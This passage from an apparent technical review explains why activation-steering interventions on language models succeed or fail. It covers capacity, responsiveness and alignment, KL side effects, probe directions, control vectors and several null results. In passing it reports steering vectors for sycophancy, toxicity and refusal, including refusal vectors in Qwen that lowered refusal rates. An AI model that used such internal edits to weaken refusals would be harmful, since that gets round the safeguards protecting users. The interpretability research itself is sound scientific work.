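Let v be a unit vector and α a small coefficient. Adding αv to the activation changes the logits by about αJv, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. Let s = Jv, so the logit of token t changes with α at the rate s_t. After the softmax, the token's probability p_t changes at the rate p_t(s_t − s̄), where s̄ is the average of s weighted by the current probabilities.

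Shafran and Geva measure a concept by P, the total probability of the tokens that express it. Let r_t be 1 for these tokens and 0 for all others. Adding up their gains gives

change in P ≈ α · (sum of r_t p_t (s_t − s̄) over all tokens) = α · Cov_p(r, Jv)

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change in P ≈ α · σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · Corr_p(r, Jv)

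The first factor, σ_p(Jv), is capacity, which measures how far a push of length 1 spreads the logits apart. A direction that raises every logit equally has no capacity, because the softmax then gives the same probabilities as before. Large changes in the logits of very unlikely tokens add little capacity, because the spread is weighted by probability.

Responsiveness, σ_p(r), equals √(P(1 − P)) because r is always 0 or 1. Here P is the total probability of the concept's tokens, so responsiveness doesn't depend on the direction. It is 0.5 when P is 50%, about 0.1 when P is 1%, and about 0.03 when P is 0.1%. It also shrinks as P approaches 100%, when little probability is left for the concept's tokens to gain.

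Alignment is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It is high when the logits that rise fastest belong to the concept's tokens. A negative value means the intervention suppresses the concept.

The token sets are a rough measure of a concept. Shafran and Geva include every token that appears in their training texts that contain the concept but never in the neutral ones. With 243 single-sentence completions of each kind, some ordinary words will meet this test by chance.

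### What extra strength can make up for

Capacity also determines how much a push changes the output as a whole. If adding αv changes the logits by αs, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is

KL = log(sum of p_t · exp(αs_t)) − αs̄ ≈ (α²/2) · (variance of s under p)

The variance of s is the square of capacity. In matrix form,

KL ≈ (α²/2) · vᵀGv, with G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) gives the same matrix and approximation.

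Suppose a unit vector has a capacity of 0.1. A coefficient of α = 5 then gives an estimated KL of (25/2) × 0.01, or 0.125. For example, the vector might raise only one token's logit, by 0.2 per unit of length, from a starting probability of 50%. At α = 5, the logit has risen by 1, the probability is 73%, and the exact KL is 0.120. With a capacity of 0.01, the same KL requires α = 50.

The table applies both formulas to a concept whose tokens start at 10%, except in the fourth row, where they start at 0.1%.

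| Case | Capacity | Alignment | α | Predicted change in P | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors favorable | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | +7.5 points | 0.125 |
| Low capacity | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 | +0.75 points | 0.001 |
| Low capacity, stronger push | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | +7.5 points | 0.125 |
| Low responsiveness | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | +0.8 points | 0.125 |
| Low alignment | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | +0.75 points | 0.125 |
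| Low alignment, stronger push | 0.1 | 0.05 | 50 | +7.5 points | 12.5 |
| Negative alignment | 0.1 | −0.5 | 5 | −7.5 points | 0.125 |

A KL of 12.5 is far outside the range in which the approximation holds, but it indicates that the output would be unrecognizable. Combining the formulas shows why the two stronger pushes differ so much:

change in P ≈ √(2 · KL) · responsiveness · alignment

For a given total change in the output, the effect of a push doesn't depend on capacity. A longer push can therefore make up for low capacity without disturbing this prediction any more than a shorter push along a sensitive direction would. A longer push can make up for low responsiveness or alignment only by changing everything else as well.

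Lengthening the vector can have side effects even when the direction has low capacity. In a stream of norm 100, a perpendicular vector of length 50 turns the activation by 26.6 degrees. The formula applies only to small steps from one activation, and the output may be much more sensitive to the same long vector at the next token. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, fluency fell below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 at coefficients of about 10 and above, so a coefficient of 50 may be unusable.

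Capacity also depends on the scale of the stream. To compare it between layers or models, a researcher can multiply it by the stream's norm, which gives the response per unit of η.

A researcher can estimate capacity without computing the full Jacobian by adding a small push with coefficient α, measuring the KL divergence, and calculating √(2 · KL)/α. If α = 1 gives a KL of 0.005, capacity is about 0.1. The push has to be large enough for the change to exceed rounding error, and a second measurement at half the coefficient should give about the same estimate.

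### Where the output is sensitive

Shafran and Geva tested the KL formula on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They pushed along 64 random directions at 14 strengths, from 0.3 to 128, and compared the predicted and observed changes. The predictions closely matched the observed changes for the next token and, with the text held fixed, for tokens up to 16 positions later.

That agreement is a little surprising given the activation plateaus described earlier, where a small push changes almost nothing and a larger one causes a jump. The plateau experiments mostly changed very early layers and moved activations toward other real ones, which may explain the difference. *FishBack* (2026), which uses G to design steering vectors, makes large changes in several steps and recalculates G after each. Low capacity at the starting point is weaker evidence about distant activations than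 about nearby ones.

To find out how many directions matter, Shafran and Geva used the eigenvalues λ_i of G, which give the squared capacity along its principal directions. The effective number of directions is

(sum of λ_i)² / (sum of λ_i²)

If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this number is 10. By this formula, the median for each model falls between 23 and 47 directions, the range given earlier. The number was between 8 and 13 in early layers and between 37 and 97 in late ones, so a vector has fewer ways to affect the output early in the network.

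If all of Gemma's sensitivity were spread evenly over 24.8 of its 3,584 dimensions, the median figure, a direction inside that subspace would have about 12 times the capacity of a random one. The difference-in-means directions had only about 1.9 times the capacity of a random direction, and the probe directions 1.4 times, so both kinds lie mostly outside the sensitive subspace.

### What happens when one factor is low

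In the main test, Shafran and Geva took 16,000 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long, and steered with difference-in-means vectors for 50 concepts at one of the last eight tokens. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of three factors, capacity, responsiveness and alignment. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the rise in the concept's probability by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment turned the rise into a fall. When all three were low, the effect was close to zero.

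Because the factors multiply, these percentages depend on how much each factor varies in the sample, so they don't show that responsiveness generally matters more than capacity. Alignment can be negative, including in the bottom quarter, which helps explain the sign reversal. The result does show that the formula's predictions hold for a push of finite size. Exactly one factor was low in 26% to 31% of the cases compared in each model.

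Responsiveness limits the effect of every vector, however well chosen. In the fluency experiment described earlier, almost all the added probability went to tokens in the top 2.5% of the vocabulary, for both random and difference-in-means vectors. This limit is fairly loose, because 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens, most of them very unlikely in any given sentence. Still, a researcher who gets a null result from a winter vector in a passage about tax law should try a passage where winter words are plausible before raising the coefficient.

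### Training probes on directions that matter

If ordinary probes use directions that barely affect the output, restricting them to directions that affect it more should make them better at steering. For each concept, Shafran and Geva averaged G over their training texts, counting effects on the next token and up to seven tokens after it, and kept the 128 directions with the highest capacity. They then trained what they call a causal probe, an otherwise ordinary linear probe whose weights they projected back into the span of these directions after every update.

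They then steered the models at every token generated from 16 neutral openings, and a judge model scored the answers for the concept and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Compared with ordinary probes, causal probes raised the median score by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Their median accuracy at detecting the concept was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes.

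Shafran and Geva chose the best of 14 coefficients, from 0.4 to 100, separately for each method, concept and layer, and tested it on openings they had not used to choose it. The ordinary probes did worse even at their best strength, so a larger coefficient would not have closed the gap.

Causal probes often did no better than the difference in means, which takes far less computing. A researcher who already has labeled examples can start with the difference in means and save causal probes for cases that require them. Billa's logit-lens score is a check that takes even less computing, but it works only for single-word answers.

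### Probing and steering at the same side effect

A probe's weights are chosen to predict a property, so they can differ from the difference in means, which measures how the average activation changes with that property. For example, suppose an activation is h = (y + n, n), where y is the property, either 0 or 1, and n is a large random number unrelated to y. The difference in means is (1, 0), but the first coordinate alone predicts y poorly because the variation in n obscures it. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the noise and recovers y exactly.

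Although the probe is perfectly accurate, whether its direction or the difference in means steers better depends on the later layers. If they respond only to the first coordinate, a unit push along the difference in means changes the value they use by 1, and a unit push along the probe's weights changes it by 0.71. If they subtract the second coordinate from the first, as the probe does, the changes are 1 and 1.41, so the probe's direction is better.

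Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the covariance of activations within each class and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary widely, as a good probe does. When λ is very large, the result is the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate within a class.

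The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer about 44% of the way through each network. Steering effects were compared at the same side effect, defined as the average KL divergence on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, so that a direction couldn't appear more effective just by disturbing the model more. The limit on this divergence was between 0.001 and 0.003. It corresponded to pushing along the difference in means by 10% of each token's norm in Llama and Qwen but only 1% in Gemma, where 10% had a side effect about 100 times as large, so equal relative strength would have been a poor basis for comparing these models.

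Probing worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept. There, a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference in means. Steering worked best closer to the difference in means, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the effect of the difference in means. The last column gives results from a repeat of the test with more closely matched texts for probing and steering.

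| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

The figure for Gemma is high mainly because the effect of the difference in means fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. Directions closer to the difference in means still steered better than the one at τ. In the initial sentiment results, which seemed to be an exception, the probe direction steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between them steered 27% to 56% better. With matched texts, that advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

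The separation between the best probing and steering directions is a more reliable finding than the exact location of the steering optimum. When the researchers repeated the original test at ten depths, the separation appeared in 59 of 60 combinations. It also appeared in the four cases where steering by rotation could reach the same side effect.

Sadeghi and Becker explain most of the pattern by assuming that only the part of a push that lies along the difference in means changes the behavior. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions at τ had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means. They disturbed neutral text less per unit of length, so pushes along them could be longer, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, which isn't enough to make up for the low cosine.

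The side effect, measured by KL, grows with the square of the push's length. For truthfulness in Llama, a push along the probe direction would have to be nearly five times as long as the limit allows to match the effect of the difference in means, assuming the effect kept growing in proportion to length. The side effect would then be about 23 times as large. When Sadeghi and Becker varied the permitted side effect by a factor of 16, the probe direction never achieved more than 27% of the effect of the difference in means for truthfulness in Llama or Qwen.

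The study's probes come from a formula, so probes trained by logistic regression on few examples may behave differently. The side effect on neutral sentences may also differ from the damage to the task itself. But the study gives good reason to also try the difference in means when reusing a probe's weights for steering.

### Reading correctness without improving it

Sometimes even the difference in means doesn't help. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to solve an arithmetic puzzle. The model combines six numbers step by step to reach a target, backtracking at dead ends. It solved 71% of the puzzles. Probes on its activations predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC (the ranking measure used in the previous study) of about 0.94 by the end of the solution.

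The researchers built directions in three ways: from probes, from differences in means, and by directly optimizing a vector to make a valid final answer more likely. They steered attention heads, MLP outputs and the residual stream at many points in the solution. These are some of the results for attention heads on 256 new puzzles:

| Direction | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
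| Difference in means | 5 | 4 |
| Directly optimized vector | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

Steering more strongly didn't solve the problem. Larger coefficients often changed more answers, but some improved and others got worse. Steering before every step instead of once mainly increased the number of spoiled answers. Using the optimized vector at its original length, instead of rescaling it to length 1, also changed more answers but spoiled more than it corrected.

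The interventions were strong enough to change the length of solutions and how often the model backtracked. In Shafran and Geva's terms, the problem is more likely alignment. The probe may detect signs that the model has already found a solution, and adding those signs to an activation doesn't supply the missing arithmetic. The signal was strongest near the end, when most of the work was done, which fits this explanation. But optimizing a vector for the right answer didn't help consistently either, so the failure isn't specific to probes.

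The evidence against a small benefit is weaker. With 5 answers corrected and 4 spoiled, the data are still compatible with a true gain of nearly 3 percentage points. The comparison of strengths used only 16 puzzles per setting, enough to detect a large improvement but not a modest one. Results from a model this small, trained on one type of puzzle, also provide little evidence about how larger models represent correctness.

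### Sensitive components that work against the vector

High capacity can also be a drawback. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a steering vector that the model reacts to most sharply. They chose a word that signals the desired behavior, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and calculated the curvature of its loss (−log p) with respect to the steering vector. They call the 15 directions with the largest curvature "sharp".

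Azizi and colleagues tested difference-in-means vectors for sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal at three layers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Only 1% to 5% of each vector's squared norm lay along the sharp directions. When they steered with that component alone, the model favored the undesired word over the desired one on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. They describe this as a reversal of the intended behavior in all 36 conditions.

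Random control vectors gave the wrong result on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, so a rate just above 50% isn't evidence that a component opposes the behavior. The sharp component gave the wrong result on more than 86% of inputs in 17 of the 36 conditions and on at least 95% in 12, all of them in Qwen or Llama. The evidence for harmful components is strong in Qwen and Llama but much weaker in Mistral.

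Removing the sharp component is simple. If it accounts for a fraction ε of the vector's squared norm, the remaining vector has a cosine similarity of √(1 − ε) with the original, or about 0.975 when ε is 5%. Vectors cleaned this way scored better than the originals in all 25 tests on generated text. In Qwen, the original refusal vectors lowered the refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, while the cleaned ones raised it to 88–98%.

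The cleaned vectors may have done better partly because they disturbed the model less. In Llama, at a coefficient of 3, the original vector caused a KL divergence of about 19, so large that the next-token distribution had little in common with the normal one. Cleaning cut the divergence to between a quarter and a third of that value. Lowering the original vector's coefficient until its KL divergence matched the cleaned vector's would show how much of the improvement comes from removing specific directions.

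The result also seems to conflict with causal probes. The main term in the curvature has the same form as G averaged over prompts, so Azizi and colleagues remove roughly the kind of direction that Shafran and Geva keep. Both methods can still help, because capacity measures the size of a direction's effect and not its sign. Ordinary probes have little capacity, so they gain from more. A difference in means already has more, and if its most sensitive component has negative alignment, removing that component helps. The number of directions also differs, since a 128-dimensional subspace would still have 113 dimensions after losing 15. Removing the top 15 directions from a causal probe and comparing the results at equal KL would test this explanation.

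### Whether a direction is correct in itself

A direction can separate two classes across a dataset, but whether it promotes a concept depends on the activation it is added to. Shafran and Geva calculated the best-aligned direction for the same concept in each of several neutral contexts. In early layers these directions were nearly at right angles, and in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. A direction from one context achieved less than 10% of the best possible alignment in another context in early layers, and at most 40% in late layers.

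This test probably exaggerates how much the useful directions differ. Each direction was the best for a single context, so it could depend on details specific to that context. A difference in means averages over many contexts, so it may transfer better. Raj's experiments with seven behaviors showed that fixed vectors work on new prompts.

A steering vector's effect can depend on which token it is added to. Shafran and Geva gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and added a direction for green. The final token had the highest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", seven tokens earlier. The predicted effect on the answer was 3.2 times as large at "green" as at the final token. When they steered only the quarter of tokens with the highest predicted effect, the overall steering score was on average 44% higher than when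 they steered the same number of random tokens.

Steering can also have less effect when the model gives the same answer consistently. Sadeghi and Becker asked factual questions and steered toward "unknown" with a difference-in-means vector. Abstentions rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma among wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again, but by only 5, 4 and 2 points among those it nearly always repeated. Low responsiveness would explain the difference if abstaining was already unlikely on the second group, though the researchers didn't measure this. A probe's confidence may not predict such differences. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence on individual medical questions and the effect of steering.

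It is more accurate to call a direction correct for a particular model, layer and set of contexts than correct in itself. Opposite effects on different prompts can cancel in the average, so researchers should also report for how many prompts the output moved in the intended direction.

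## Finding out why an intervention had no effect

When an intervention seems to have no effect, the code may have a bug, the intervention may be too weak or applied at the wrong layer or tokens, later layers may cancel it, the measure may be too coarse to detect its effect, or the model may not use the direction for the behavior. The table lists checks for these causes, roughly from least to most effort. It's best to run them in order, because a coefficient sweep wastes compute if the code never changes the activations.

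| Check | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the stream change by exactly the intended vector? | A bug explains the null | The code works at that point |
| Is η similar to that of pushes that work at similar layers? | The push may be too weak | A weak push is less likely |
| Does the change survive to the last layer? | Later layers cancelled or outgrew it | Later layers probably didn't absorb it |
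| Does the target's logit rise? | The cause is still open, so continue | The text was too coarse a measure |
| Does a stronger push, of either sign, change the behavior before the text breaks down? | Weakness doesn't explain the null at this layer and these tokens | The original push was too weak |
| Does the push work at other layers or at more tokens? | The choice of site is a less likely cause | The original site was wrong |
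| Does a vector known to work have an effect in the same setup? | The setup may be unable to detect any effect | The null is about this direction and behavior |
| Does the vector do more than control directions? | Nothing yet ties the behavior to this direction | The effect depends on the direction |

### Running the checks

Comparing runs with and without an intervention shows how its effect changes through later layers, and can also reveal a bug. *GEMS* (2026) includes a layer-by-layer log of this comparison for a vector added at layers 9 to 20. The norms are identical up to layer 8, before the intervention starts. The steered norm is 9% larger than the unsteered norm at layer 9, 3.4 times as large at layer 18, and only 9% larger again at layer 31. Ordinary growth in the unsteered norm accounts for part of the later decline in this ratio. Between layers 20 and 25, the unsteered norm rose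 from 20.0 to 39.7, while the gap between the two norms shrank by only 28%.

Comparing the norms of the residual stream with and without the intervention is enough to confirm a strong intervention, but it can miss a weak one. At η = 0.1, the added vector is one-tenth as long as the stream, and if the two are at right angles, it lengthens the stream by only 0.5%. It's safer to subtract the original stream from the modified one and inspect the difference. This check should include generated tokens, since the code can apply the intervention correctly to the prompt but not to the text the model generates.

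No value of η guarantees an effect, so it helps to also compare the push with the natural gap, which is the average distance along u between the activations for texts with the property and those for matched texts without it. A push much shorter than this gap moves the activation less than a real change in the text would. It also helps to measure how much the model's behavior differs between the two kinds of text. If the unmodified model behaves the same on both, a push as long as the natural gap is unlikely to change the behavior, even if the direction is correct.

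Checking the logits can help you decide whether to try a stronger intervention. If the next-token distribution has barely changed, the intervention may be too weak for that layer, or later layers may have reduced its effect. If the distribution has changed a lot but the target has not become more likely, the direction probably has low alignment with the target in these contexts, and a stronger intervention will mostly do more damage.

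### What control directions hold fixed

Raj used three kinds of control direction to test what an intervention does when it shares some of the steering vector's properties but not its learned direction.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched random | Length of the push | How much the push disturbs the output |
| Label-shuffled | Length, examples and method of extraction | Which example in each pair counts as positive |
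| Off-target-KL-matched | Average disturbance on unrelated prompts | Length of the push |

The norm-matched control is the random vector of equal length described earlier. For the label-shuffled control, Raj swapped the positive and negative examples in each pair with probability one half, then averaged the differences and rescaled the result as usual. For the off-target-KL-matched control, Raj adjusted the coefficient of a random vector until its KL divergence on 48 prompts about the other six behaviors was within 10% of the steering vector's.

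A random vector of the same norm is a fairly weak control for a difference in means, because random directions tend to have less capacity and so usually disturb the output less. Matching the KL divergence instead largely removes this advantage, so any remaining difference in effect comes mainly from alignment.

Raj tested 20 directions of each kind at all 109 operating points from the sweeps. At these points, the steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124 on new questions. The table pools the results for the four models. Its last column gives the share of operating points where the steering vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the controls.

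| Control | Average effect | Steering vector above the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched random | 0.001 | 96% |
| Label-shuffled | 0.001 | 72% |
| Off-target-KL-matched | 0.003 | 84% |

These averages are good evidence that the learned directions matter. The percentages are only descriptive, as Raj notes, because 20 directions are too few to estimate a 97.5th percentile well.

Label-shuffled vectors have almost no average effect, yet they are the hardest to beat. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found a likely reason in *SteerCheck* while testing a vector that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They compared it with 320 directions from each of three families, all adjusted to a KL divergence of about 0.1 on neutral prompts. The vector shifted the logit difference between the two answers by 4.23.

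| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Number that beat the steering vector | Standard deviation of cosine with the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Random, within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Label-shuffled | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

Many shuffled vectors point partly along the steering vector or partly against it. Their effects cancel when averaged, but some steer nearly as well as the original. The four that steered better than the original all had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with it.

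More examples don't solve this problem. Let d_i be the difference between the activations in pair i, and let u be the unit vector along the average difference. The shuffled vector's component along u has a standard deviation of rms(d_i · u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the n pairs. The vector's length is about rms(‖d_i‖)/√n. Dividing one by the other cancels √n, so the cosine has a standard deviation of roughly

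A = rms(d_i · u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

In Qwen3-14B, A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. If a steering vector does no better than shuffled controls, the controls may contain too much of that vector. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting A and the cosines, which doesn't require running the model again.

Random directions can also have a nonzero average effect. In this experiment they averaged 26.5% of the steering vector's effect, far more than in Raj's experiment. A random vector and its opposite are equally likely, so the average would be close to zero if the model's response were linear. The result suggests that disturbances tended to push the model toward the same answer whatever their sign. Someone who compared the steering vector only with the unsteered model would have attributed this general effect to the vector's direction.

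A steering vector can outperform random directions without having exactly the right direction. Control directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the steering vector produced 73% of its effect. This result comes from one behavior at one layer of one model, so the percentage may differ elsewhere.

Controls can also help explain why a steering vector has no effect. If random vectors of the same length barely change the next-token distribution either, the intervention was probably too small for that layer. If they change it a lot and the steering vector doesn't, the steering vector may lie along directions with unusually low capacity to affect the output.

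### Positive controls

A positive control is a vector that should work. It's most informative when it shares the layer, tokens, strengths and type of outcome with the main test. Luo and colleagues used a vector that makes a model continue English text in French. It passed their full set of tests in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so other vectors weren't bound to fail those tests.

They also built artificial vectors for the sycophancy test. They computed the direction g that improves the behavior score fastest and mixed it with a random unit direction n at right angles to it:

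v(t) = t · g + √(1 − t²) · n

This vector has a cosine of t with g. Detection at a given t required at least three of four such vectors to exceed the 95th percentile of all three control families.

| Cosine t | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 1.70 | 2.50 | 3.42 | 3.94 | 4.27 |
| Detected? | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The real steering vector had a cosine of only 0.154 with g. A null result under this rule would therefore be weak evidence about directions as good as the one tested. The threshold is strict largely because of the shuffled vectors. If the rule had compared the real vector only with random directions, a cosine between 0.05 and 0.07 would have been enough. Luo and colleagues advise anyone who reports a negative result to include the alignment at which their test begins to detect an effect.

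### A null result in medical reasoning

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* reports an unusually thorough null result. It examines "overthinking", in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets a medical question wrong after long reasoning even though it usually answers that question correctly. One probe distinguished overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the larger class. Another distinguished overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

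The study then tested whether 29 steering settings could correct the errors on 1,273 questions. The main method changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). The study lists nine possible objections and a check for each.

| Possible objection | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code doesn't work | Steer refusal with the same code | Refusals changed as expected (p = 0.008) |
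| The vectors come from the wrong token | Take them from the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 points, none significant |
| One direction isn't enough | Use up to five directions | No improvement |
| Sampling temperatures differed | Build and test the vectors at the same temperature | −6.7 points |
| The measure is insensitive | Count changed answers | 38% to 56% changed |
| A fixed vector is too simple | Train a small nonlinear network to edit the stream | +2.8 points (p = 0.025) |
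| Any direction would do the same | Delete ten random directions | +0.3 points on average |
| A better prompt would be enough | Try seven prompts | No significant gain |
| One layer isn't enough | Steer three or five layers | +0.2 and −1.6 points |

The push was probably strong enough to affect the model's behavior. At a coefficient of 1.5, the added vector had about 17% of the stream's norm, so η was about 0.34 at the largest coefficient, 3. Some of the changed answers may be due to sampling, since accuracy without steering varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. The right baseline for them is the number of answers that change between two unsteered runs. But steering along a direction shared by all the kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, which sampling can't plausibly explain. A bug or complete absorption by later layers is therefore unlikely.

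The positive control was weaker than you would expect from its p-value. The researcher steered refusal at layers 26 to 28 with coefficients from 2 to 6, while most of the medical tests used layers near 16 and coefficients of at most 3. Refusals rose from 4 to at most 9 out of 50, and steering toward compliance had no clear effect. This shows that the code can change behavior, but not that the medical settings were adequate. A second control, which added a truthfulness vector at the last layer, raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 0.3 to 3.1 points, but none of these gains was significant. So the study has no successful example of steering improving multiple-choice accuracy.

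The statistics don't rule out a small benefit. An equivalence test found that the main method's effect was smaller than 2.5 points in either direction (p = 0.039). The paper also argues that if the true effect were at least 2.5 points, the chance of seeing all 29 settings near zero would be below 10⁻¹⁵. That calculation isn't convincing, because the settings share the same questions and many similar vectors, so they are far from independent.

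Deleting the overthinking direction gave a different result from adding it. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points (p = 0.010), as 131 wrong answers became correct and 177 correct answers became wrong. The paper suggests that correct reasoning may depend on the direction itself or on other directions that overlap with it. Either way, the drop is evidence that the model uses at least some of the information along the direction.

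However, the random deletions may not be a fair comparison. The steering vectors have length 1 before scaling, so the figures above imply a stream norm of about 8.8. The stream's component along a typical random direction in 4,096 dimensions is then only about 0.14. If its component along the overthinking direction is much larger, deleting that direction does more damage partly because it removes more of the stream.

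The nonlinear network's results suggest that a fixed vector may be the wrong kind of edit. The network's average edit was about as long as the largest linear push (3.07), so extra strength doesn't explain its advantage. But its gain of 2.8 points is smaller than the 3.4-point spread across unsteered runs, and it made 104 correct answers wrong while correcting 140.

The most plausible remaining explanation is that the direction detects the errors but is poorly aligned with the change needed to correct them. If it also overlaps with useful computation, that would explain why pushing along it spoils as many answers as it fixes. The study is much weaker evidence that no linear intervention could help, a limitation noted in the paper.

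### A null result on paper and realized losses

People often take more risks after a loss that exists only on paper than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether Gemma 3 4B uses the same distinction. They computed a direction from 756 matched pairs of prompts by subtracting the average layer 18 activation for open outcomes from the average for settled ones. The settled version lay further along this direction 91% of the time on new pairs and 81% of the time on the prompts used in the steering test.

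Walsh and Barkett then added the unit direction at the final token, with coefficients from −50 to 150. They asked the model for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The table shows the average changes.

| Coefficient | −50 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager (francs) | +11.8 | +7.2 | +8.2 | +15.2 | +12.8 |
| Risk preference | +0.094 | +0.013 | −0.025 | −0.050 | −0.080 |

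The median change was zero in every case. Walsh and Barkett conclude that the direction doesn't reliably control risky choices. They argue that weakness alone doesn't explain the null result, because even a weak intervention should have the opposite effect when its sign is reversed, and this one didn't.

This argument works only if the experiment can detect a weak effect. If the true effect is smaller than the noise, the measured changes at −50 and 50 can easily have the same sign. Intervening in either direction can also raise wagers by disturbing the model in general. The risk preferences show a possible reversal, since they rise at −50 and fall steadily from 50 to 150. The trend is tiny and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so it could be noise or a weak effect.

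The median change isn't sensitive enough to settle this, because it stays at zero even when 40% of the answers move in the same direction and the rest don't change. The model also failed to give a usable answer to about a quarter of the prompts, and dropping these could bias the averages. Measuring the probability of each possible answer would avoid both problems.

Walsh and Barkett don't report the stream's norm, so η is unknown. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports mean norms of about 3,300 at layer 12 and 19,400 at layer 31 in a 46-layer Gemma model. If norms in Gemma 3 4B are similar, the largest push had an η of roughly 0.8% to 4.5%. That isn't necessarily weak, because a single dimension accounts for nearly all of the norm in this model.

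The natural gap is a better guide here. Matched prompts in the steering test differed by an average of 137 along the direction, compared with 417 in the training pairs. Only the push of 150 exceeded the smaller gap, and none came close to the larger one. The only negative push was just over a third of the smaller gap. The range of strengths was therefore narrow, especially on the negative side.

A second test asked the model to label each scenario as realized or paper. The share of "realized" labels rose from 14.0% to 19.8% at a coefficient of 100 and fell to 12.0% at −100. Accuracy, which stayed near 50%, is the wrong measure of this effect because the same push was applied to both kinds of scenario and should have shifted all the labels the same way. The change in labels suggests that the code worked and that the direction has some influence on the output, but that influence was weak even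 on the question closest to the direction's meaning. Walsh and Barkett treat the test as diagnostic only, because it used a slightly different direction and repeated the instructions in some prompts.

Walsh and Barkett favor the explanation that the direction tracks the meaning of the text but doesn't affect which numbers the model chooses. Consistent with this, the difference in projection within matched pairs barely correlated with the difference in the unsteered model's wagers (r = 0.07) or risk preferences (r = 0.00). But the push may also have been too weak, or applied at the wrong layer or to the wrong tokens. The earlier tokens still described the original scenario, so later layers could use that description after the push. They limit their conclusion to this configuration, and suggest testing layers 14 to 22 and steering every token.

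### When a large vector works for the wrong reason

Raising the coefficient until the behavior changes can lead to the opposite mistake, because a very large vector may act through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this with function vectors, which average the outputs of attention heads that help a model infer a task from examples. The tasks were changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each test prompt contained ten examples with shuffled answers, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. A matching prompt had the correct answers.

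To get a reference effect, the researchers replaced the final token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. This made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts. Adding the function vector at one layer achieved 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. However, the vector was much longer than the median natural difference in activation between the shuffled and correct prompts, by a factor of 77 in Qwen and 26 in Llama. The table gives the effects of several vectors as percentages of the reference effect.

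| Added vector | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual length | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural difference | 1% | 2% |
| Natural difference for that prompt, lengthened to match | 61% | −10% |
| Average natural difference, lengthened to match | 61% | 9% |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector, same length | 18% | −32% |

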